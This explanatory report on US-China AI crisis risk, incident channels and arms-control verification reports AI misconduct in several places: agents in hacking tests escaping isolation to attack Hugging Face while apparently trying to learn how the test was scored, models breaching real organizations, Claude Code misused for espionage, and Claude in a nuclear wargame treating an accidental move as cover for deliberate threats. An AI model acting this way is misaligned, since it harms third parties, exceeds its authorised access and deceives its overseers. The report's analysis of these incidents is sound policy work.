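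An AI error reportedly came close to causing such a response, though it didn't involve hacking. On September 26, 2026, the day after Washington announced a channel with Beijing for AI incidents, an AI-assisted intelligence report misidentified a Chinese ship in the Middle East and claimed that it was carrying material for a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials learned that the report was wrong. This account is second-hand, from the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, which took it from an article in The National Interest.

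### The cybersecurity dilemma

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan applied Jervis's security dilemma to hacking. Governments often break into foreign networks for defensive reasons, such as finding out what a rival's hackers are planning. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into computers used by Chinese hackers to see what they were stealing. But the access that lets a spy copy files often lets an attacker delete them too, so spying and preparing an attack can look the same to the victim.

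The timing of a break-in doesn't help the victim tell spying from preparation for an attack. Breaking into a well-defended network can take months, so a government that wants to be able to disable it in a war has to get in during peacetime, just as a spy would.

AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, add a third possibility, which is that nobody ordered the intrusion. When Russia attacked Ukraine with the NotPetya malware in 2017, the malware accidentally spread and damaged companies around the world, but somebody had still chosen to launch an attack. An intrusion by an AI agent could instead come from a company's test that went wrong.

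A government caught hacking could also falsely blame a runaway AI agent, which would make it harder for anyone to believe a company whose agent really had run away.

### When nuclear forces share the target

In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment described a related danger that arises when nuclear and conventional forces share systems, which he calls entanglement. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear missiles but also help defend against conventional ones. In a war over Taiwan, China might attack the satellites to get its conventional missiles past American defenses, and Washington might think a nuclear attack was coming. Under American policy in 2018, the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in response to an attack on its nuclear warning or command systems.

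Acton later argued that cyber espionage could cause the same alarm. A government that found foreign software in a communications network used for nuclear orders couldn't be sure that the software would only copy data. L in the formula would be enormous, so even a small chance of attack might justify some response. A mistaken nuclear strike would be just as catastrophic, which should make leaders hesitate to launch one. But they might disperse missiles or raise alert levels, and the other side would then have to interpret those alarming signals.

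An AI agent collecting passwords might enter a network shared with nuclear command systems without any information about the network's purpose. This is unlikely, because governments usually keep those systems separate from the public internet, but an agent might still reach a supplier or an ordinary military base that shares some equipment with them.

### How long the facts took

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. The company concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used it to attack about 30 organizations worldwide, including government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The hackers had told Claude it was testing defenses for a security firm. Anthropic published its accusation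 on November 13. Beijing replied, as it usually does, that it opposes hacking, and no crisis followed.

The hackers, whom Anthropic judged to be Chinese, used an American model. A victim that identified the model but not its users might have suspected the wrong country. Anthropic could trace the campaign because it ran the model and could examine the hackers' accounts. If the hackers had run an open model on their own computers, no AI company would have had account records to examine.

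Intruders attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, between July 11 and 13, 2026, and the company disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI didn't discover until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills, according to its technical report on the incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

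Other incidents took longer to come out. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. One model's malicious software package, distributed through PyPI, a public software library that programmers worldwide use, ran on 15 systems. Australia's government learned of an incident involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, only months after it happened.

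Governments can do little to speed this up if the evidence is on a company's servers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes crisis exercises in which governments relied on whatever the AI developer chose to share. It suggests that public funding and procurement could give governments more leverage over developers.

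### If the victim were a Chinese ministry

Hugging Face and OpenAI could sort out most of the facts between themselves, without needing a foreign government to trust them. If the agents had broken into China's finance ministry instead, Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of programs working together, possibly from servers belonging to an American company that has had a Pentagon contract since 2025. For the first week, American diplomats could truthfully have said only that they knew nothing about it, and they would have said the same if the NSA had been responsible.

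OpenAI would then explain that its agents had been trying to find out how a test was scored. That seems to have been true of the Hugging Face attack, but Beijing would have little reason to believe the explanation. The company could offer its records as proof, but these might reveal how an unreleased model worked and which software flaws it had exploited. Washington, which briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, might refuse to let a Chinese ministry see the records. METR's findings would also help less, because Beijing probably wouldn't accept an American organization as a neutral investigator.

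Such a breach is plausible. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites that summer, and a runaway test could also reach other governments' sites.

A precedent from before AI is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people in May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo. The US government said the CIA had picked the wrong building, partly because of outdated maps, but the Chinese government rejected this explanation. Crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing, and China suspended talks on military matters and human rights. China did not retaliate with force, and the two governments agreed on compensation before the end of the year.

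A more recent case suggests that Beijing can keep a hacking complaint separate from its other interests. On October 19, 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a long hacking campaign against the center that keeps the country's official time. Trump and Xi still agreed to a truce in Busan 11 days later.

Beijing might treat a breach by AI agents as one more case of American spying, or keep quiet to avoid embarrassment. Either would be harder if the agents had stopped payments across the country or caused deaths. Even then, Beijing could respond through trade, for instance by letting its suspended minerals ban take effect again.

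### What officials do in exercises

RAND has tested how Americans might respond to a cyberattack by AI agents. In its "Robot Insurgency" exercise, players act as the president's senior national security advisers. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, intelligence agencies confirm that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out.

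Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four runs with 50 players in total, of whom 17 were current or former officials and the rest analysts. The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favored |
|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and move to head off Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait |
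| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A runaway AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

Washington could hardly prepare to fight China and ask for its help at the same time. Fear of further attacks also pushed players toward more aggressive responses. But they found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

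*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven other games, which RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026. In these games, China exploits American anger about AI and then escalates to physical attacks on AI facilities. The players also struggled to decide who was responsible, and how to respond, soon enough to be useful.

News of a breakthrough could also start a crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe six runs of a scenario in which players learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more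 worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Both groups wanted a way to check the technical claims.

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces another game, Breakwater, which addresses the question more directly. It examines when rivals might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other's AI progress, and how their beliefs about AGI timelines affect the risks they take. RAND calls its findings so far initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they can't yet support a firm conclusion. In an older game, Intelligence Rising, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying its AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

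None of these games can show what real leaders would do. The players know that nobody will die, and the games last only a couple of hours. In Robot Insurgency, all the players were American officials, so the game didn't test how Beijing would react. People in the same room also influence each other, so four runs are closer to four independent observations than to 50. The designers also choose the crisis, and a game that begins with 26 deaths can't show how often a real intrusion would cause that many.

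Rich Girven of RAND says the wider series of games, which had reached 52 runs of nine scenarios, aims for preparedness rather than prediction. The games are useful for that purpose because they show what information officials would need and don't have.

Most games also miss the attacks that players considered but decided against. Tantalus, a cyber deterrence game its creators describe in War on the Rocks, is meant to capture these. Players choose an action, hear the other players' threats, and then decide whether to go ahead.

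### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had AI models play the leaders instead. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash commanded rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Each model appeared 14 times, counting games against itself twice.

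| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule meant to imitate accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. The opponent could see the action but not that it was accidental. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, and some models tried to exploit them. Claude, for instance, reasoned that its own accident could provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats.

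When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The models could choose among eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, but never chose any. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenarios.

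Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several earlier AI models tended to escalate in simpler simulations. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a simulated US-China crisis. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

These results are weak evidence of how Trump or Xi would behave. Payne assigned the models' leaders particular personalities, including an unpredictable one, and some scenarios presented backing down as disastrous. His study hadn't been peer reviewed when Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* covered it, and companies have since released newer models. Payne suggests that a common training method, which rewards answers that human raters prefer, may contribute to the escalation. A commentary in War on the Rocks describes this explanation as reasonable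 and suggests that developers could use the results to adjust how they train models.

The study is more relevant to officials who ask an AI model for advice during a crisis. Both governments have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but those humans could still follow bad advice. A model that gave cautious advice in routine testing might recommend a much riskier action when told that a decision was due within the hour.

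### Why hacking has rarely escalated

The best reason to expect restraint is that governments have usually shown it. A 2014 study by Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states engaged in cyber conflict from 2001 to 2011, and that most of it was mild. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack that did the same damage.

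The United States and China have a similar record. In 2015 Washington discovered that hackers had stolen personal records of about 22 million people from the government's personnel agency, and officials linked the hackers to China. That September, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would support hacking companies for commercial gain. In 2023 American agencies and Microsoft revealed that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had entered American infrastructure networks. US officials believed the group was preparing to disrupt those networks in a future crisis, the more alarming of Buchanan's two interpretations. The officials responded with public warnings and an operation to remove the group's software from hundreds of devices.

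Both governments spy, so neither can easily treat spying as a cause for war. They can also keep an intrusion secret while they decide how to respond, and the time it takes to identify who was responsible has sometimes let tempers cool. This delay is dangerous mainly when leaders feel they have to act before they know the facts.

AI may change some of these conditions. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts is the main reason past cyber operations have not had strategic effects, and that AI will ease that shortage. AI companies also publish some incidents, which makes those incidents harder for governments to ignore quietly.

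Incidents may become more common too. Jackson expects AI accidents to become routine, because companies are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already too complex for anyone to foresee every failure. If there were 100 serious incidents a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a crisis, the chance of at least one crisis would be about 10 percent a year. But experience with harmless accidents might make officials less likely to assume the worst, which would lower the chance per incident.

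That experience would help least during a military confrontation. *Red Kraken*, a game from the Washington think tank CSIS, is set during a Taiwan crisis in summer 2027. Chinese forces have effectively cut off the island, and American intelligence has detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks needed to send troops. If a runaway test agent were found in an American port's computers at that point, officials would probably mistake it for the attack they were expecting.

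## What agreements exist, and what would make restraint hold?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. American officials say the two presidents also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. But no agreement limits how powerful an AI system either country may build, and neither has a reliable way to check what the other is building. A limit would probably last only if each side could confirm that the other was complying without exposing its own secrets, and if the weaker side thought the terms made it safer too.

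### What the two governments have agreed

| Date | Occasion | Result | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AI talks in Geneva | An exchange of views | No joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government's account of the meeting |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | A dialogue between the governments on AI | Official statement |
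| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A channel for AI incidents, and another round of the dialogue in the autumn | Separate texts with different wording |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails" for AI, and human involvement in major military decisions | Spoken remarks by Trump and his treasury secretary |
| November 2026 | Trump, Xi and Putin in Shenzhen | Talks on reducing nuclear risks | Joint declaration |

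At the Geneva talks, American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. Biden left office without a second round. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They also agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability," in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by the phrase.

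Trade negotiators now run the AI talks. This is practical, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, because the trade teams already meet often. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident alerts to Chinese officials in New York in September and kept chip controls out of the proposal. That separation is sensible, but it may not last if the same officials handle both subjects, because a negotiator who is losing an argument about chips could easily postpone a meeting about safety.

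According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge. He also expected the dialogue to help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems."

The Shenzhen meeting nine days later produced more promises but little detail. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi favored minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he told reporters the two countries would "do some joint guardrails," which KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) described as a new position for him. At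 the same press conference he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins," his abbreviation for "super intelligence."

Bessent also announced on November 20 that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the summit includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its account, the Chinese Foreign Ministry says AI should stay under human control but mentions no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

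The declaration with Russia is at least a joint text. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it sets no date or format for the dialogue and doesn't mention AI. Beijing also seems unlikely to discuss limits on warheads soon. In the state-run Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) calls three-way negotiations "neither fair nor realistic" while China's arsenal is so much smaller.

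### Has any of it started working?

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on November 27, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). By early December, no public report had confirmed that it took place. The two governments may disagree about whether they missed a deadline. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that in September the White House promised an exchange "by November," while the Chinese text used "in November." Either government could argue that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen counted as that exchange.

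Trump and Xi are expected to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A broad AI agreement there seems unlikely, because Washington has asked the G20 not to govern the technology, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

The US and China have agreed to have an incident channel, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used it. The White House hasn't said what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements also don't explain who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

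The older military contacts are in better shape. The two armed forces discussed crisis communication in Washington on November 2 and 3, and safety at sea and in the air in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). China went ahead with the Shanghai meeting two days after the new American chip rule, which is mildly encouraging. But a dispute over Taiwan would be a harder test. Beijing called off the same maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then US House speaker, visited the island, and they didn't resume until 2024.

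### Before anyone can send a warning

A government can't warn its rival about an incident it hasn't heard of. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law or regulation specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed reporting laws, but two federal bills have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that leading technology companies signed at the White House in September commits them to find and fix safety problems, but doesn't require them to tell a regulator or set a deadline for doing so. A new federal task force, the "Super Intelligence Force," is working on reporting arrangements, but has no power to enforce them.

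The US government also has little capacity to investigate for itself. By Lee and Hedlin's figures, the Commerce Department's AI testing center has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released just one.

China has the opposite problem. Its government can order companies to hand over information, but several ministries and agencies share oversight of AI, and none specializes in the safety of frontier models. Many people with the right skills work at private research institutes that can't demand access to a company's best model or its internal records. An alert from Washington could therefore reach a Chinese official with no quick way to verify it.

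These gaps would be fairly easy to fix, and neither government needs the other's permission. Washington could require prompt reports of serious incidents, and Beijing could put one agency in charge of receiving and checking alerts.

Dependence on two men is harder to fix. Bessent said in his November speech that the relationship between the presidents now defines relations between the countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Trump's term ends in January 2029. The Geneva dialogue began under one American president and restarted in a new form only two years later, under another. A channel with permanent staff, written procedures and regular tests would have a better chance of surviving the next change of president.

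### What the 1963 hotline could and couldn't do

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct link. The hotline used teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular myth, because written messages gave leaders time to translate and think.

The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading toward the area were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. Two days later, the Soviet premier used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop its advance. In 1979, President Carter complained over the hotline about the Soviet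 invasion of Afghanistan and publicly called Leonid Brezhnev's reply false.

A hotline delivers messages faster, but it can't make them honest, and it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States.

Johnson could reassure Moscow because he knew where his planes were going, but a president may not know what an AI company's agents are doing. OpenAI needed about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Until then, even with a perfect hotline, the US government could have said only that it had not ordered an attack and was asking its companies to check. That message would be more believable if the two governments had already used the hotline for smaller incidents.

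### Why arms control is rare

To slow the race, the two countries would need to agree to limit what they build, which a warning system doesn't do. Such agreements are rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, attributes this to the difficulty of inspection. Each side needs to see enough of the other's program to know it isn't cheating, but what the inspectors learn may also help one side defeat the other. If no level of inspection is both revealing enough and safe enough, the two keep arming, even though both would save money by stopping.

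Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement saves each country 4. A country that cheats gains 10 if it isn't caught and loses 10 if it is, so inspectors need at least an even chance of catching it. With battleships, watching the shipyards might be enough, and might reveal secrets worth only 1 to an enemy. Each country would then be 3 better off with the agreement. If inspectors had to read military software to get an even chance, and the secrets they learned were worth 6 to an enemy, each country would be 2 worse off and would refuse to sign.

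One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq in the 1990s, where UN inspectors needed wide access to be sure that Saddam Hussein had given up his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. But he had reason to fear that the same access would help the United States attack him, and American intelligence reportedly used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War. They estimate that the three cases account for almost 40 percent of all the world's arming over two centuries.

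Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) to technologies with both military and civilian uses. They ask how easily an inspector can tell the two uses apart, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is also deeply integrated, a closer look exposes far more than what the agreement limits. Agreements are least likely when both conditions hold.

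Both are largely true of AI, which is why Vaynman and Volpe suggested marking military systems so that inspectors could recognize them. Uranium enrichment plants also have both civilian and military uses, but there are few of them, and an inspector can visit one without learning how a country's banks, hospitals and air force work. Inspecting a general-purpose AI model might reveal something about all three.

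### How unequal powers once fixed a ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 shows that a leading power and a weaker one can sometimes agree to stay unequal. After the American offer to scrap ships that opened the conference, five countries accepted these limits on the total displacement of their capital ships:

| Country | Limit in tons | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
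| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

They also agreed to a ten-year halt in building capital ships, with a few exceptions, and limited each new ship to 35,000 tons.

Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American total. It settled for 60 partly because the United States could have outbuilt it by a much wider margin, and partly because American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew the lowest ratio it would accept. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Without strong bases nearby, the larger American fleet would have had trouble fighting in Japanese waters, so Japan's smaller fleet was enough for defense.

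The treaty needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build in a yard that foreign attachés and newspapers could watch. Countries could therefore check its main limits without running into Coe and Vaynman's problem. Cheating on details was easier. In 1936, after an accident brought the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* into dock at Gibraltar, the British found that it was well over the legal weight.

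The navies also competed in whatever the treaty left out. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies built more of them until another treaty in 1930 limited their number too. Many Japanese naval officers regarded Japan's lower ratios as a humiliation, and later in 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted the new treaty. In December 1934, as the military gained power in Tokyo, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would withdraw, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

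The ratio lasted almost 15 years. It failed because Japan's leaders no longer wanted the kind of security it gave them, and better verification wouldn't have changed their minds.

A ratio for AI would be much harder to negotiate. American companies have about seven times as much compute as Chinese ones, which is far more lopsided than five to three. China would be unlikely to accept seven to one permanently, and a US government that has promised "unchallenged" dominance would struggle to defend five to three. An agreement might also need an equivalent of the promise about Pacific bases, to make the weaker side safe without making it equal. For instance, a verifiable limit on missile defense might reassure Beijing more than a few extra chips would.

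Tonnage was also a more durable measure than compute is. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance with language models had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a fixed limit on compute would, after two years, allow performance that had originally required eight times as much. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and argue about it each time.

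### Could anyone check a limit on compute?

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement focus on chips, because they are the part of AI that is easiest to see and count. An inspector would have to answer three questions.

1. **Where are the chips?** Few factories make advanced ones, so a register could follow each chip from the factory. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering an electronic signal. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometers away.
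2. **What are they computing?** In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the training, and an inspector would rerun small parts of it to check that the fingerprints match.
3. **Are there other chips that nobody declared?** Satellite images, electricity use, purchase records and whistleblowers could all help to find a hidden data center.

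Inspectors wouldn't have to look at every chip. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1 percent of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss every chip used in that run is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. The fingerprints reveal little about a model, since nobody can reconstruct the model from one. Rerunning parts of the training would expose more, so Shavit suggests doing it on computers both sides trust.

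None of this is ready to support a treaty. Chips now in use don't record fingerprints in a form that is secure against government tampering. The two governments would also struggle to find a supplier they both trust. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden means of tracking or disabling them, and Nvidia denied that they did. Beijing would be unlikely to accept American monitoring hardware on Nvidia's word, and Washington would trust Huawei's hardware even less.

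Undeclared chips are the most serious gap, because the sampling calculation is valid only if inspectors have a complete list of chips. If the highest estimates of chip smuggling into China are right, the smuggled chips would be enough for a very large training run. A limit on training would also fail to cover some ways of improving a model with little compute, such as distillation.

Verification could still become good enough to catch the largest violations, which would matter most. A country hiding 500 chips might not gain much. But governments would have to start developing the equipment years before they needed it, and put it into new chips as the old ones wore out.

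### Slowing down, riding it out or offering assurances

Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and then seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported. The order makes sense because evaluators already working inside American companies could later help verify an agreement with China. Developing the tools for a slowdown, as the computer scientists' letter asked that month, would need even less trust.

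Neither government has offered to slow development. Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, and Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, supports dialogue with China but wrote after the September summit that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." Xi has asked for coordination on safety. According to Lee and Hedlin, Chinese officials have visited the country's AI companies to discuss restricting the release of their most advanced models. Such restrictions would be a real constraint, but companies could still develop models they don't release.

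The "Rideout" plan that Frelinger and Mueller wrote for RAND requires nothing from China. The term comes from nuclear planning, where riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond, so nobody has to fire in a hurry. Washington could start making its AI industry resilient now, without inspectors. But if China fears American superiority, it would be more alarmed by an American AI industry that it couldn't disrupt.

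Mutual assurance falls between the two. Each side promises not to do the things the other fears most, and gives something up to make the promise believable. For example, Michael Mazarr proposes that the US and China pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. Another example is a promise to keep military decisions under human control.

| Strategy | What it needs from China | Could anyone check it now? | Main weakness |
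|---|---|---|---|
| A negotiated slower pace | Equivalent limits on Chinese companies | Only partly | Hidden chips, and disagreement over who stays ahead |
| Rideout | Nothing | No check needed | Doesn't slow the race or remove China's fear of it |
| Mutual assurance | Matching promises about conduct | Some promises, mostly after someone breaks them | Cheap promises prove little |

The promise to keep humans in charge of military AI shows how hard it can be to check conduct. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer who approves a computer's recommendation every ten seconds is involved in each decision, but an inspector looking at the screen couldn't tell whether the officer had thought about any of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank,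 told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on the machine.

Other assurances would be easier to verify. If the two countries promised to report any AI agent that escaped into the other's networks, each could compare the reports it received with the intrusions it found. If they promised to announce their largest training runs in advance, each could roughly check the other's announcements against satellite images and electricity use. Neither promise would require Washington to give up its lead or Beijing to accept a permanent second place, so both would be much easier to negotiate than a limit on how fast they develop AI. They would also give the two governments some practice at checking each other before they tried to negotiate such a limit.
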